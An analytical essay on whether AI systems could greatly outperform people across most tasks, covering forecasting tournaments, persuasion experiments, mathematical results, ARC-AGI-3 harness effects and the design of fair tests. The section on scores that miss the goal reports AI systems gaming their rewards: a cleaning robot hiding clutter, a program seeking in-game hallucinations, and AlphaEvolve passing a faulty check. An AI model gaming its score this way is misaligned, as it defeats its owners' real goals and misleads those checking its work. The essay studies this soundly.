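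A dispatcher can't know on Monday which road will be closed on Thursday, but she can keep a spare van and change the routes when she hears about the closure. An optimiser could reroute a hundred vans within seconds. A limit on how well anyone can predict one event therefore doesn't set the limit on how well they can achieve the goal.

Chaos, like other physical limits, restricts people as well as machines. It rules out a large lead for machines only if people already predict nearly everything that can be predicted. That seems unlikely, since weather forecasts have improved steadily for decades.

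But correction works only while it is still possible to act, and some decisions, such as the dispatcher's bid for a three-year contract, are binding from the start.

### Barak and Edelman on long-term goals

Company leaders and politicians make many decisions of this kind. Barak and Edelman argue in *AI will change the world, but won't take it over* that extra intelligence is less useful for such decisions. They call a goal short-term if people can judge the result on its own merits, as they can with a bridge design or a piece of software. A strategy for a company's next ten years is long-term, because nobody can judge it with confidence until the company has carried it out.

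Barak and Edelman argue that looking further ahead at first takes more skill, which gives skilled forecasters an advantage. But unavoidable uncertainty also grows, and beyond some horizon even the best forecaster does no better than a simple rule of thumb. Machines would therefore have their greatest advantage at intermediate horizons. They accept that an AI engineer may well dominate human engineers, but doubt that a company run by an AI would do much better than one with a human chief executive and AI engineers and advisers.

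They support this with Swedish men's scores on the army's entrance tests, from a study by Dal Bó and colleagues. The population average is about 5 and the standard deviation about 2.

| Occupation | Cognitive score | Annual earnings (thousand kronor) |
|---|---|---|
| Mayors | 6.2 | 679 |
| Members of parliament | 6.4 | 802 |
| Chief executives, 10–24 employees | 5.8 | 675 |
| Chief executives, 25–249 employees | 6.2 | 1,046 |
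| Chief executives, 250 or more employees | 6.7 | 1,926 |
| Doctors | 7.4 | 640 |
| Lawyers and judges | 6.8 | 568 |
| Economists | 7.0 | 530 |
| Political scientists | 6.8 | 513 |

The politicians and chief executives score lower than the doctors and economists, though they earn more. Barak and Edelman reason that if fast information processing were the key to leadership, leaders would come from the top 0.1 per cent of scorers.

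The scores may reflect how each occupation selects people. Doctors have to pass exams that probably test much the same skills as the army's tests, while voters choose politicians for other reasons. AI Impacts points out that a trade-off between intelligence and another useful trait, such as charisma, would explain the data equally well. Suppose the two traits are independent and matter equally in a job, and an employer hires the best 1 per cent on the combined score. Those hired will average about 1.9 standard deviations above the mean in intelligence, compared with 2.7 if the employer had considered intelligence alone, but the lower figure doesn't mean that intelligence is unimportant in the job.

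In the table, chief executives of the largest companies score higher than those of small companies, which counts against the argument. Barak and Edelman's definition of a long horizon includes the number of people involved, so the largest companies should benefit least from intelligence.

Barak and Edelman reply in a footnote that companies pay chief executives so much that they would hire cleverer ones if cleverness helped. This assumes that boards can recognise what helps, but Barak and Edelman say elsewhere in the essay that people often disagree about how well a chief executive has done, even with hindsight. And companies can hire only humans, so their choices reveal little about the value of abilities that no human has.

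The division of occupations is doubtful too. Many companies plan for the next quarter, while mathematicians may work on a programme long before its usefulness is clear. A commenter on the essay mentions Richard Hamilton's programme for proving the Poincaré conjecture, a famous problem in geometry. It was not at all obvious that the programme would be useful until Grigori Perelman turned it into a proof.

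AI Impacts accepts part of the argument but restates it. In its version, chaos reduces the benefit of each further increase in intelligence, but doesn't make the best possible performance easier to reach, because good rules of thumb are hard to find and to apply. A machine's advantage at running a company would then be smaller than one might expect, but not necessarily close to zero.

Barak and Edelman also argue that long horizons make machines hard to train. If each step of a plan had a 10 per cent chance of leading to a dead end, only about one in 200 attempts at a 50-step plan would earn any reward to learn from. A chess program can compensate by playing millions of games, but nobody can rerun a decade of a company's history. This is a good reason to expect slow progress by trial and error, but it doesn't limit how good a strategy can be.

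### A prediction about forecasting and persuasion

The Knight First Amendment Institute's *AI as Normal Technology*, a 2025 essay by the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, makes a similar claim in a testable form. They think there are few real-world cognitive tasks in which AI can "blow past human performance", as it does in chess. In many other areas, they expect randomness in the events themselves to cause a high "irreducible error", and they think people are already close to that limit.

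"AI as Normal Technology" predicts that AI won't "meaningfully outperform trained humans", particularly teams and especially teams with "simple automated tools", at "forecasting geopolitical events (say elections)". It makes the same prediction about "persuading people to act against their own self-interest". It concedes that the wording leaves some slack, for example over how to treat minor human weaknesses such as impatience.

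Forecasts of a chance event have some irreducible error, even when the forecaster knows the exact odds. Suppose an event has a 70 per cent chance of happening, and the penalty for a forecast is the square of its distance from the outcome, which counts as 1 if the event happens and 0 if not. A perfect forecaster says 0.7 and has an expected penalty of 0.7 × 0.3² + 0.3 × 0.7² = 0.21. A forecaster who says 0.6 has an expected penalty of 0.22. Nearly all of the second forecaster's penalty is unavoidable, so perfect knowledge of the odds seems to add little.

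But the same difference can be worth a lot of money. If a betting market sells a contract for 60 pence that pays £1 when an event happens, someone who knows the true chance is 70 per cent makes an average profit of 10 pence per contract, or 17 per cent. Whether an improvement is meaningful depends partly on how it is measured, as it did with delivery routes and chess.

### Forecasting tournaments in 2026

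Differences in human skill suggest that most people are not near the limit of prediction. A 2015 study by Barbara Mellers and colleagues, described in Hindustan Times' *Artificial intelligence now beats some of the best human forecasters* (2026), compared ordinary forecasters with "superforecasters", the best in the field. The superforecasters could tell which events would happen 300 days ahead as reliably as the others could at 60 days. Predicting five times further ahead on the pinball table would require enormously more precise measurements. Ordinary forecasters evidently had more room to improve at predicting geopolitical events than pinball allows, but the superforecasters might still have been close to the limit.

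The forecasting website Metaculus compares bots with its Pro Forecasters, a selected group with strong records. Most of the bots are language models with added programs that search for information and combine several forecasts. Wilson (2026), in *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results*, reports a bot team's average score per question against a team of professionals. A score of zero means the teams did equally well, and a negative score means the professionals did better.

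| Season | Bot team's score against the professionals |
|---|---|
| Third quarter of 2024 | −11.3 |
| Fourth quarter of 2024 | −8.9 |
| First quarter of 2025 | −17.7 |
| Second quarter of 2025 | −20.03 |
| Spring 2026 | −1.25 |
| Summer 2026 | −0.26 |

In the summer of 2026, ten professionals competed against the ten best bots. The professionals' lead was tiny compared with the variation between questions, and chance alone would produce a difference at least that large about 94 per cent of the time (p = 0.935). So the bots have caught up, or nearly caught up, though four of the ten professionals beat every individual bot. A team of all 274 bots scored −12.08, much worse than the ten best.

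Language models without added programs lag behind the specialised bots. In February 2026, Metaculus projected that such models would pass the combined forecast of its users by April and the professionals by mid-2027. As of May, the models were approaching the users' forecast but still far from the professionals, according to Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Superforecasters Are Here* (2026).

The Forecasting Research Institute announced in July 2026 that AI had probably reached parity with skilled human forecasters on ForecastBench, a separate test that the institute runs. De Neufville (2026) explains in *Tetlock Among the Machines* that parity here means the two are statistically indistinguishable. He had written a year earlier that language models couldn't compete with the best human forecasters. He has changed his mind, though he now also works with Preseen, a company that builds AI forecasters.

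The most widely reported result is weaker evidence. In September 2026 an AI won the Metaculus Cup for the first time, in a seasonal contest with hundreds of entrants. Other AIs came second and fifth, and people came third and fourth. But the contest has only about fifty questions, so luck matters a lot. Partway through the summer contest, only two of the people in the spring top ten were in the top ten again, and Preseen's bot had fallen from third to 40th.

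Betting profits are also hard to interpret. One of Preseen's developers reportedly turned $35 into $1.94 million in seven months on Kalshi, a prediction market. Astral Codex Ten suggests that speed explains much of this, because a bot can look for mispriced bets in hundreds of markets every week, while a person may need hours for each. The developer said he couldn't do it again because his AI had already taken most of the easy profits. We also hear more about bots that made large profits than about those that didn't.

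The clearest advantages of forecasting bots so far may be speed and low cost. Astral Codex Ten asked FutureSearch's bot whether the rate of colds in the United States would halve by 2040. After five minutes and 8 dollars' worth of computing, it gave a probability of 7 per cent. Preseen's bot gave 8.8 per cent, and a human superforecaster gave 5 to 10 per cent. Asking a team of superforecasters can cost tens of thousands of dollars and take weeks.

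None of this refutes the forecasting prediction, which concerns meaningfully *outperforming* trained people. Metaculus's questions also cover science, technology and health as well as geopolitics, so an overall score doesn't isolate the events Narayanan and Kapoor had in mind. We would expect parity at this point whether they are right or wrong, because machines will catch up with people either way, then stall if people are close to the irreducible error or keep improving if they are not. The bots' gain between spring and summer 2026 was too small to distinguish from chance, but one season is too short to show a plateau. Astral Codex Ten expects a good idea of the answer within a year and a decisive answer within two.

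### Experiments on persuasion

There may be a low limit on how persuasive a machine could be. Barak and Edelman remark that greater intelligence is little help in talking a dog out of a bone or a child out of a toy. AI Impacts adds that parts of the brain behave chaotically, typically on timescales of less than a second. If so, a machine couldn't simulate a particular person and test thousands of messages on the simulation. It would have to rely on general knowledge of how people react, as human persuaders do. This doesn't settle how much better that knowledge could become, or how much better than humans a machine could use it.

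*AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) reports four experiments that tested this directly, with 18,978 conversations. In three of them, British participants rated their agreement with a policy position from 0 to 100 before and after chatting by text with a persuader for a median of 14 minutes. The software chose at random whether the persuader was a person or an AI system, and participants weren't told which. The researchers compared the results with those of people who had chatted with an AI about something non-political.

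The human persuaders included 56 elite debaters, four of them world champions, and the best tenth of 1,154 people in a persuasion tournament. The debaters chose the issues, were paid for about eight hours of research and could win up to £1,000.

| Human persuaders | Shift in agreement, in points | AI's lead, in points |
|---|---|---|
| 132 ordinary people | 4.7 | 8.2 |
| 87 top performers from the tournament | 7.2 | 5.6 |
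| 56 elite debaters | 8.3 | 4.6 |
| 19 professional canvassers | 6.9 | 5.9 |

The AI systems shifted opinions roughly one and a half times as far as the debaters did. Among people who initially opposed the position, 48 per cent supported it after talking to an AI, compared with 24 to 34 per cent after talking to human persuaders, depending on the group. No individual human persuader had an estimated effect above the AI average.

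Forty-three of the debaters came back for two four-hour sessions with a coaching tool. They could practise against the AI, read its instructions and see what it would have written at any point in their old conversations. Their effect rose to 9.7 points, but the improvement was not statistically significant, and the AI still led by 4.1 points.

The AI's advantage came largely from its speed. Its messages averaged 294 words and appeared within a second, while the debaters took about 95 seconds to write 54 words. When the researchers made the AI write at the debaters' length and pace, its lead over the coached debaters disappeared. This counts against Narayanan and Kapoor's claim that limits on human speed are irrelevant in most areas outside games such as chess.

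The chat software may also have slowed people down, as Hackenburg and colleagues acknowledge, because it didn't allow copying and pasting and people couldn't type while waiting for a reply. A team of debaters with a library of prepared answers, which is close to the team with simple tools in the prediction, might have closed much of the gap. The AI beat the best individuals under these conditions, but the experiments didn't test the best team with its tools.

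The number of factual claims in a conversation predicted its persuasive effect well, whether or not the claims were accurate. The AI made about 12 claims at human speed and about 37 at full speed, where it was 4.2 points more persuasive. If the effect keeps growing with the logarithm of the number of claims, another 4.2 points would take another roughly threefold increase, to about 114 claims. At the AI's usual length per claim, that is nearly 6,000 words, more than most people could read in 14 minutes. Reading speed may therefore limit this method, though a machine might still become more persuasive by choosing its claims better.

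Most of the effect had faded when the researchers contacted participants again five to ten months later. The AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 to 1.9 points, and the human persuaders' from 7.3 to 0.4, which is indistinguishable from zero. The AI still led by 1.5 points. All the participants had volunteered for paid studies and were talking to strangers, so a trusted friend might do better than the AI or the human persuaders.

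In the final experiment, participants could give any part of a £1 bonus to Save the Children after talking to either an AI or a canvasser from a firm that had raised money for the charity for seven years. Compared with a neutral conversation, the canvassers increased the average gift by 6.6 pence and the AI by 21.3 pence. About four and a half months later, neither had a detectable effect on a new donation decision.

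The prediction about persuasion concerns acts against people's own self-interest, which these experiments hardly test. People lose nothing by changing their minds about a policy, and although giving to charity costs money, many do it willingly. Narayanan and Kapoor had already raised this objection to an earlier test, in which participants could give up a £20 bonus to charity. A better test would be whether an AI could talk people into a choice they would clearly regret, such as a bad investment, but researchers can't easily run that experiment ethically with large sums.

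The results count against the prediction's premise that people are close to the limit of what persuasion can achieve. An AI shifted opinions much further than champion debaters did, and raised three times as much money as professional canvassers. Defenders of the prediction can still argue that persuasion has a much lower limit when it goes against people's self-interest than when it concerns their policy opinions.

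*AI is Not Normal Technology*, a critical response to the essay, counts the predictions about forecasting and persuasion among those that evidence has falsified or soon will. That is premature for forecasting, and for persuasion it holds only if one ignores the condition about self-interest. In *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology*, Narayanan and Kapoor say that many limits on the power of AI lie outside the systems, so improving the systems couldn't remove them. On that view, much of their case would survive a failed prediction about what machines can do. But the broad claim is about how well machines could perform, so it matters a great deal whether the forecasting bots stall at the level of the best people.

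## What results in narrow domains show about the tasks people face

Most of optimisers' clear wins over people so far come from games, contests and mathematical problems, but most people do other things at work. A win in one domain should change our view of the others more if that win would have been unlikely were the broad claim false.

### Weighing a single result

Suppose someone thinks the broad claim is as likely to be true as false, and then hears that a program has beaten the best humans at yet another game. If the claim is true, such a win is very likely, say with probability 0.9. But it is also fairly likely if the claim is false, say 0.6, because programs could be superb at games and mediocre at most other work. (These numbers are invented, and so are the probabilities in the table below.)

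Dividing the one probability by the other gives the likelihood ratio, here 0.9 ÷ 0.6 = 1.5. Bayes' rule then says that

new odds = old odds × likelihood ratio.

Odds of 1 to 1 become 1.5 to 1, which is a probability of 1.5 ÷ 2.5, or 60 per cent.

| Observation | Probability if the broad claim is true | Probability if it is false | Likelihood ratio | New probability, starting from 50% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
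| Win in another game | 0.9 | 0.6 | 1.5 | 60% |
| No win in that game | 0.1 | 0.4 | 0.25 | 20% |
| Win in an open-ended task | 0.5 | 0.1 | 5 | 83% |
| No win in that task | 0.5 | 0.9 | 0.56 | 36% |

Success in an open-ended task, such as running a company for several years, would raise the probability of the claim much more than another game win, because it would be very surprising if the claim were false. This holds even though such a success is less likely than a game win if the claim is true. Failure at a new game would now be stronger evidence than success, also because it would be more surprising.

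The wins in several games aren't independent, so multiplying their ratios overstates the evidence. Four ratios of 1.5 would come to about 5, as much as one open-ended win. But once a program had mastered Go by playing against itself, the same method was likely to work for chess whether or not the broad claim is true, so the ratio for the second win is close to 1.

People can also disagree about the probabilities themselves. Someone who expects machines to excel at games and hardly anywhere else, as Narayanan and Kapoor more or less do, would put 0.9 in both columns for a game win, so a win would not change their view.

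### Which tasks get tested

Researchers tend to try tasks that they think a machine can manage, and companies tend to announce successes. As a result, even a win on an open-ended task can be weak evidence about how machines would do on the other tasks people face.

Suppose a company's system would win at half of all open-ended tasks if the broad claim is true and at a tenth of them if it is false. The company tries twenty unrelated tasks and announces one win. It was almost certain to have a win to announce if the claim is true, but it also had an 88 per cent chance of at least one (1 − 0.9²⁰) if the claim is false. The likelihood ratio for the announcement is therefore about 1.14, which raises the probability of the claim from 50 to 53 per cent. A win on a single task chosen in advance would have a ratio of 5 and raise the probability to 83 per cent.

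The full count of wins and attempts would be far more informative. Ten wins in twenty attempts would favour the broad claim by about 27,000 to 1, while two wins in twenty would count against it by about 1,600 to 1. The company could make the same announcement in both cases.

This problem came up in August 2026, when OpenAI announced ten mathematical advances by its model Astra. eWeek's *OpenAI's New Astra Model Made 10 Math Advances* notes that the company had tried other major problems without success but didn't disclose how many. OpenAI disclosed more about a larger release in October. It had given a model about 4,000 problems, according to International Business Times' *OpenAI Releases 722 AI-Written Math Papers Claiming Hundreds of Breakthroughs*, and published 722 manuscripts covering 372 groups of results. A much more useful figure than the number of manuscripts is the success rate,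 roughly one group of results for every eleven problems.

Lists of automated tasks are biased too. People hand a task over to machines only once a machine does it well enough, so machines look excellent on any such list. A list of the tasks people still do for a living has the opposite bias. Insurers and observatories once employed people to do sums, and machines now do those sums billions of times faster, but a survey of today's jobs wouldn't include that work. A fair count would start with everything people did in some earlier year and follow every task, including those that machines have since taken over.

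Some testers deliberately choose tasks that suit people, as the organisers of the 2026 AtCoder finals did. A machine's win on such a task is stronger evidence than usual for the broad claim, because it would be less likely if the claim were false.

### What games have and other tasks lack

Games and most benchmarks have fixed rules, a clear score and fast feedback, and simulating them takes little compute. Many of the tasks people face lack some or all of these features. If better methods could supply the missing ones, success in games would be better evidence about other tasks.

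Fixed rules matter because a program can keep relying on what it has learned. A learning system can often work out the rules without being told them, but it does worse if they change. Its own actions may change them. *Take Goodhart Seriously* (Maier, Maier and David, 2025) gives the example of a recommendation system whose suggestions alter what its users want. Similarly, if a delivery planning program sent forty vans a day down a quiet street, the residents might get the council to close it. Frequent retraining helps with gradual changes, but neither programs nor people can have data about a rule that doesn't exist yet.

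In Go, a computer can work out the result of any move with very little computation. For other tasks, a system can learn a simulator from records of what happened before. Goldfeder, Wyder and colleagues (2026), in *AI Must Embrace Specialization via Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence*, regard such "world models" as a promising way to try out plans before acting. But records leave things out. Maier and colleagues describe an image-recognition program that had seen insects mostly on leaves and failed when they appeared on other backgrounds. A planner that searches a faulty simulator thoroughly may well settle on a plan that works only in the simulator. Real trials can correct this where they are easy to run. A delivery company gets new data every evening, but a company considering a merger has perhaps a few dozen past cases to learn from, none of them very similar.

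Better methods have so far supplied a clear score more convincingly than any other feature. Mathematicians used to need weeks or months to check a long proof, but a computer can check one written in Lean. A mathematician still has to confirm that the formal statement matches the original problem and judge whether the result matters (SiliconANGLE, 2026). There is nothing like Lean for a ten-year business strategy. A panel of experts could score the plans, but AI systems have already proved more persuasive than champion debaters, so a high score might show only that the plan came with persuasive arguments.

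Fast feedback is often the hardest to supply. When a medical trial would take years, researchers can measure an early sign instead, such as a drop in blood pressure, but that replaces the original goal with a different one. They can also try to learn more from each trial, and this is where better methods can help most.

These gaps affect people too. A chess player learns within hours that a plan was bad, while a chief executive may never find out. People therefore probably fall further short of the best possible performance in tasks with slow, unclear feedback than they do in chess. Machines may have more room to surpass them in those tasks, though doing so will be harder.

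### When the score misses the goal

Even a clear score can measure the wrong thing. Dharna and colleagues give the example of a cleaning robot whose owner wants everything put away where it belongs. If the robot's training rewards it for reducing visible clutter, it may push things under tables or into the wrong cupboards. The robot could be superhuman by its score, but its owner would prefer a mediocre human cleaner.

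This also happens with real systems. One of the 26 cases that Dharna and colleagues collected is a program that appeared to succeed by seeking out drug-induced hallucinations inside a video game. AlphaEvolve found answers that passed a faulty check without solving the problem.

More search can make this worse. Suppose one in 100,000 possible delivery plans exploits a flaw in the scoring, for instance by recording a parcel as delivered when the van merely passes the house. A dispatcher who considers twenty plans has about a 1 in 5,000 chance of coming across one. An optimiser that tries a million plans will find about ten, and they will come out on top because they have the best scores. (These numbers are invented too.)

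Maier and colleagues go further and argue that developers can never state their intentions exactly, and that training never achieves the stated objective exactly. With enough optimisation, they argue, these mismatches probably make results get worse as the score improves, and nobody can tell in advance when that will start.

How much this weakens the broad claim depends on the task. In chess the score and the goal are the same, and in a delivery round the company can check afterwards whether customers received their parcels. The dispatcher can then fix the flaw and run the search again. Such flaws are much harder to fix when the damage appears only years later. But companies have the same difficulty with people, who also learn to meet targets in ways nobody intended.

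### General models on mathematics

Most of the programs in earlier sections could each do only one thing. General AI models are a more direct test of transfer, because the same model can work on mathematics, puzzles and programming.

Entrepreneur's *AI Benchmark Scores Don't Tell the Whole Story* reports that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra scored 97.6 per cent on FrontierMath Tier 4, a set of research-level problems with known answers. So few problems are left to solve that this test can no longer measure improvement. Open problems can still measure it, and nobody can have learned their solutions in advance.

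Thomas Bloom's catalogue of problems posed by the mathematician Paul Erdős lists 1,217, of which 652 were unsolved in August 2026. *FrontierMath Erdős* (Adamczewski and Bloom, 2026) turns 68 of the unsolved problems into a benchmark. Bloom chose those he considered most interesting and difficult, and included only problems for which a human solution would merit a paper in a leading journal. A model gets one attempt at each problem, with $300 of computing, 72 hours and no internet access. It must produce a proof or disproof in Lean, and a separate program checks it.

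Epoch AI's *Announcing FrontierMath Erdős* (2026) gives the first results. Astra solved two of the 68 problems, and four other leading models solved none. Astra solved three more in further attempts with larger budgets and different set-ups. It solved one problem on each of six attempts, for 47 to 271 dollars each. Another 172 attempts were on problems it never solved. All the attempts cost over 220,000 dollars in total, or about 44,000 for each of the five solutions.

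For the same money, mathematicians would almost certainly have scored zero rather than three per cent. A mathematician would work for perhaps a day for 300 dollars, and none had solved any of these problems by August. However, writing the proof in Lean makes the task much harder than mathematicians' usual work. When an OpenAI model settled another Erdős problem earlier in the year, the ordinary proof took 18 pages and the Lean version ran to 1.2 million lines, mainly because it had to include a proof of a known result that was missing from the Lean library.

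The count has risen quickly since then. Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Erdős* (2026) reports that 17 of the 68 problems had been solved by 29 October, counting solutions by people and by AI systems outside the benchmark. A quarter of the list was solved in under three months. Many of the solutions came from OpenAI's October release. They don't count towards any model's score because they didn't follow the fixed budget.

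The status of that release as a whole is less clear. Mint's *Why are mathematicians concerned about OpenAI's AI solving problems that stumped researchers* reports that OpenAI withdrew three manuscripts within a day because of a sign error and revised 14 others. According to Fakti's *OpenAI publishes 722 papers on 372 math problems*, a company representative said that it had published about half of the results without full verification. Techno-Science's *An AI produces 719 novel mathematical proofs* (2026) reports that about 42 per cent of the main results have a Lean version. The advisory group of mathematicians that OpenAI consulted has not endorsed the findings. So a large part of the release is probably correct, but nobody outside the company has yet established how much.

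The best-known result is a solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, the question of whether the equations for fluid flow can break down. OpenAI's *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (2026) presents a proof that they can, with a version in Lean. Mathematicians who spoke to NPR for *AI solved one of math's hardest problems. Humanity learned nothing (so far)* (2026) believe the 166-page proof is correct but have so far learned little from it. Javier Gómez-Serrano, one of the mathematicians who tested AlphaEvolve, said the proof was "not written for humans".

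The AI system determined whether a mathematical statement was true, which no human had done, although several mathematicians thought a solution was close. Its proof has achieved much less at the separate task of helping people understand fluids. Some AI proofs do more for understanding. Quanta Magazine describes an earlier one that used a branch of mathematics nobody had successfully applied to the problem, and within days related techniques had solved other important problems.

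These results support the broad claim more strongly than success at another game would, because until recently only a few thousand people could do research mathematics. But mathematics has all four features that make games suitable for machines, now that Lean can provide a score by checking proofs. It is still uncertain how far the results carry over to running a hospital or a haulage company.

### Unfamiliar puzzles

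ARC-AGI-3 tests whether a system can learn something new. Its small turn-based games come without instructions, so the player has to find out by experiment what the actions do and what the goal is. The games are deterministic, so the same action in the same situation always has the same effect. People can solve all of them.

Astra has two very different scores on this test, which come from two harnesses. A harness is the software that shows a model the current state of the game, passes on its actions and controls what it can remember. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* gives the best result for each harness.

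| Harness | What the model keeps from one request to the next | Best score | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | Notes that it chooses to write | 62.7% | $26,098 |
| Provider Adapter | Its earlier reasoning, with long histories condensed | 99.9% | $18,817 |

Playing in the Standard harness rather than the Provider Adapter is like losing your train of thought after every move and having only a notepad. Memory affected the score more than thinking time did. With reasoning effort set to "none", Astra still scored 96.7 per cent in the Provider Adapter, well above its best score in the Standard harness.

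ARC Prize, which runs the test, uses the Standard harness to compare models from different companies on equal terms. The Next Web's *OpenAI's AGI number came from a harness, not the model* points out that many reports compared Astra's 99.9 per cent with 7.8 per cent for OpenAI's previous model, although the lower score came from the Standard harness. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) describes how the company had already tripled the older model's scores in July by letting it keep its reasoning and condense its history. The Provider Adapter seems fairer for a comparison with people, because the human players kept their memory between moves.

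ARC Prize also counted actions. In the Provider Adapter at its highest effort setting, Astra needed fewer actions than the human baseline on 96 per cent of levels, and about half as many on average. This bears on the question of feedback, because slow or expensive trials matter less for a system that learns from fewer of them. ARC Prize had expected people to keep needing fewer actions even after machines could finish the games, so the result is stronger evidence for transfer than an expected win would have been.

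But the baseline is low. ARC Prize tested about 500 members of the public, without selecting them for skill at puzzles, and set the baseline at the median number of actions among those who completed each level. Astra is better than a typical person at these games, but the comparison doesn't show that it beats the best human players. Skilled puzzle players who had practised on similar games might need far fewer actions than the median. ARC Prize also says the games don't represent the complexity and open-endedness of the real world.

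### Open-ended research

In research, someone has to decide which question to ask, which experiments to run and when the evidence is good enough. People still make some of these decisions in the mathematical work. According to eWeek, they select problems whose answers software can check, and the models then search for solutions.

ARC-AGI-3 is a little more open-ended because the player has to discover the goal, but each game's goal is still fixed. ARC Prize is still exploring how to test open-ended innovation. We therefore can't infer from high scores on mathematics and puzzles how well the same models would do at research that nobody has divided into well-defined problems.

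If today's models did badly at research, that would be weaker evidence against the broad claim than the table of invented numbers might suggest, because the claim is about what optimisers can exist. Today's models could easily fail at research whether or not much better ones are possible. High scores on well-defined tasks also may not carry over to ordinary work. The blogger thezvi writes in *AI #197* that GPT-6.2 Astra, a later version, is more intelligent but has got worse at many kinds of useful work, though this is one user's impression and not a measurement.

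### People with tools

Grace compares AI systems with people who have the best available tools, including AI tools. She argues that if people always have tools with much the same abilities as systems that act on their own, those systems may never have a large lead at important tasks.

Grace lists some advantages that an independent system might keep. People might have no equivalent tool. A system that carries out a whole task can also fit every step to the final goal, which a tool that does only one step can't do. Finally, using one's own abilities is smoother than using a tool. Someone quick at mental arithmetic may buy cheaper groceries than someone who would have to get out a calculator. But for a large financial decision anyone will take the trouble to use the calculator, so the advantage disappears. She therefore expects the lead to be greatest for brief, fast tasks and possibly small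 for large, important ones.

This objection fits some of the evidence. The AI persuader lost its lead over coached debaters when it had to write at their length and speed, and AlphaEvolve did best with an expert in charge. But the objection is about how much an independent system would add when people already have many tools. If a team matches an optimiser only because it copies the optimiser's answers, the optimiser is still far better than people at that task.

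When people and a program work together, we can measure what each contributes by removing one at a time. Suppose dispatchers with a planning program save 60 minutes a day compared with dispatchers working alone, and the program alone saves 58. The dispatchers then add two minutes. If the program alone saved only 20, the dispatchers would add 40, and it would be misleading to call the program superhuman at the whole task.

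Grace also warns against comparing one machine with one person and then expecting the machine to outdo a whole society. The Manhattan Project took about a hundred thousand people several years, even with John von Neumann, an exceptionally clever mathematician, working on it. A machine somewhat cleverer than von Neumann might have shortened the project, but it couldn't have replaced everyone else.

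She makes an exception for tasks that depend on the best individual. If mathematical problems were graded by difficulty, and several people could solve grade 9 but nobody could solve grade 10, then society as a whole couldn't solve grade 10 either. A machine that could would be better than all of humanity but only slightly better than the best person. Some of the Erdős problems may be like this, which would make the solutions weaker evidence of headroom than they first appear.

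However, the Navier–Stokes proof came from many agents rather than one machine mind. International Business Times' *OpenAI Says AI Agents Solved $1M Navier-Stokes Math Problem In 88 Hours* reports that roughly 10,000 of them worked together for about 88 hours and exchanged 2.7 million messages. That is up to 880,000 agent-hours, as many hours as 440 people work in a year. An hour of an agent's work isn't equivalent to an hour of a mathematician's, but AI agents, like people, can evidently work as a large organisation, and a company can assemble this one in days. Grace herself guesses that AI systems will be better than people at coordinating.

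### Specialists and generalists

Goldfeder and colleagues, who include the AI pioneer Yann LeCun, raise another objection to the single-system claim, arguing that AI should aim for specialisation instead of generality. They propose "Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence" as the goal, meaning AI that can learn to exceed humans at any task humans can do, and can also learn useful tasks that humans can't. They would measure it by how quickly it learns new skills.

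They argue that Magnus Carlsen seems brilliant at chess only because other humans are bad at it, and conclude that human intelligence is a collection of special skills that evolution favoured. They then cite the no-free-lunch theorem, and add that a system that spreads limited resources over endlessly many tasks has almost nothing left for each. In practice, training one network on several tasks can cause "negative transfer", where the tasks compete for the network's capacity and it gets worse at some of them. AlphaFold succeeded by concentrating on proteins, and they argue that folding laundry should be left to a different AI.

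Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, and Elon Musk reply that this confuses general intelligence with universal intelligence. In their view, a brain is general because it could learn anything computable, given enough time, memory and data. Goldfeder and colleagues answer that real brains never have enough time, memory or data, and handle only a tiny fraction of possible problems.

They are right about that, but the single-system claim covers only most of the tasks that matter to people. Those tasks are limited in number and share a good deal of structure, so neither the no-free-lunch theorem nor the argument about endlessly many tasks applies directly. Training on one task can still worsen performance on another, which is called negative transfer. The size of this effect depends on the size of the network and on how much the tasks have in common. When they have a lot in common, training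 on one can improve performance on another, as Goldfeder and colleagues acknowledge.

A general system also doesn't need to beat specialised programs to be far better than humans. The best chess program is rated some 800 points above Carlsen, so a general system rated 300 points below that program would lose to it badly but still be about 500 points above any human.

A general system can also build its own specialists. In a separate test, ARC Prize let Astra write and run code, and Astra made new tools for each game. For a maze with guards, it began with a program for finding routes, then added one for combat and one for predicting patrols, and checked their predictions against what happened. Goldfeder and colleagues accept something similar, that a general system might match a specialist if it recreates specialisation internally. Little disagreement then remains about what is possible. Specialists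 may still be much cheaper, as classical planners are, and companies may prefer them for that reason.

### What a strong test would need

A result could discriminate much better between the broad claim and its negation if researchers designed the test for that purpose.

To avoid selection bias, researchers would fix the tasks in advance and publish every result, including failures. To test the broad claim, they would also have to draw the tasks at random from a list of what people do, because even a perfect test of one task supports only the narrow claim. Fifty tasks would give a rough answer. If machines were far better at 30 of them, the estimate for the whole list would be about 60 per cent, with a margin of error of around 14 percentage points. Researchers would also need to weight the tasks on the list by importance.

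The opponents should be the best human teams, with their usual tools and a good reason to try hard. FrontierMath Erdős has no human competitors, and ARC-AGI-3 uses members of the general public. A year of a top surgeon's or chief executive's time costs far more than any computing budget mentioned here, which may be why comparisons with such teams are rare.

Both sides should have the same time and budget, and the comparison should preferably be repeated at several budgets. With 300 dollars per problem, a machine would probably beat mathematicians on the Erdős list. With ten years and a few million dollars per problem, the mathematicians might win, and a comparison at only one budget would miss this difference. The results would go out of date quickly. Genewein and colleagues estimate that the cost of running a fixed AI workload falls at least fourfold each year. At that rate, the work that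 cost Epoch AI 220,000 dollars would cost about 14,000 two years later.

Someone independent should do the scoring. In October 2025 an OpenAI manager announced that GPT-5 had found solutions to ten unsolved Erdős problems. According to The Decoder's *Leading OpenAI researcher announced a GPT-5 math breakthrough that never happened*, Bloom explained that the model had found existing solutions that he had missed. A proof checker wouldn't have caught this mistake, because the solutions were correct. Outsiders also need access to the system. According to Engadget's *OpenAI just posted hundreds more results on major math problems*, OpenAI says that a single agent with a single prompt produced nearly every paper in its October release, but the MIT mathematician Andrew Sutherland told Scientific American that people should treat this as unverified until others can repeat it. On open-ended tasks,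 the judges shouldn't know whether a person or a machine did the work.

Where possible, the test should include a proven limit on the best possible score, like the minimum length of a delivery round discussed earlier. If the best human teams are far from the limit, there may be a lot of room for improvement, even if today's machines do no better. In ARC-AGI-3, the shortest solution for a player who already knew the rules would serve the same purpose. Where no such limit is known, the test would have to rely on comparison with the best human teams.
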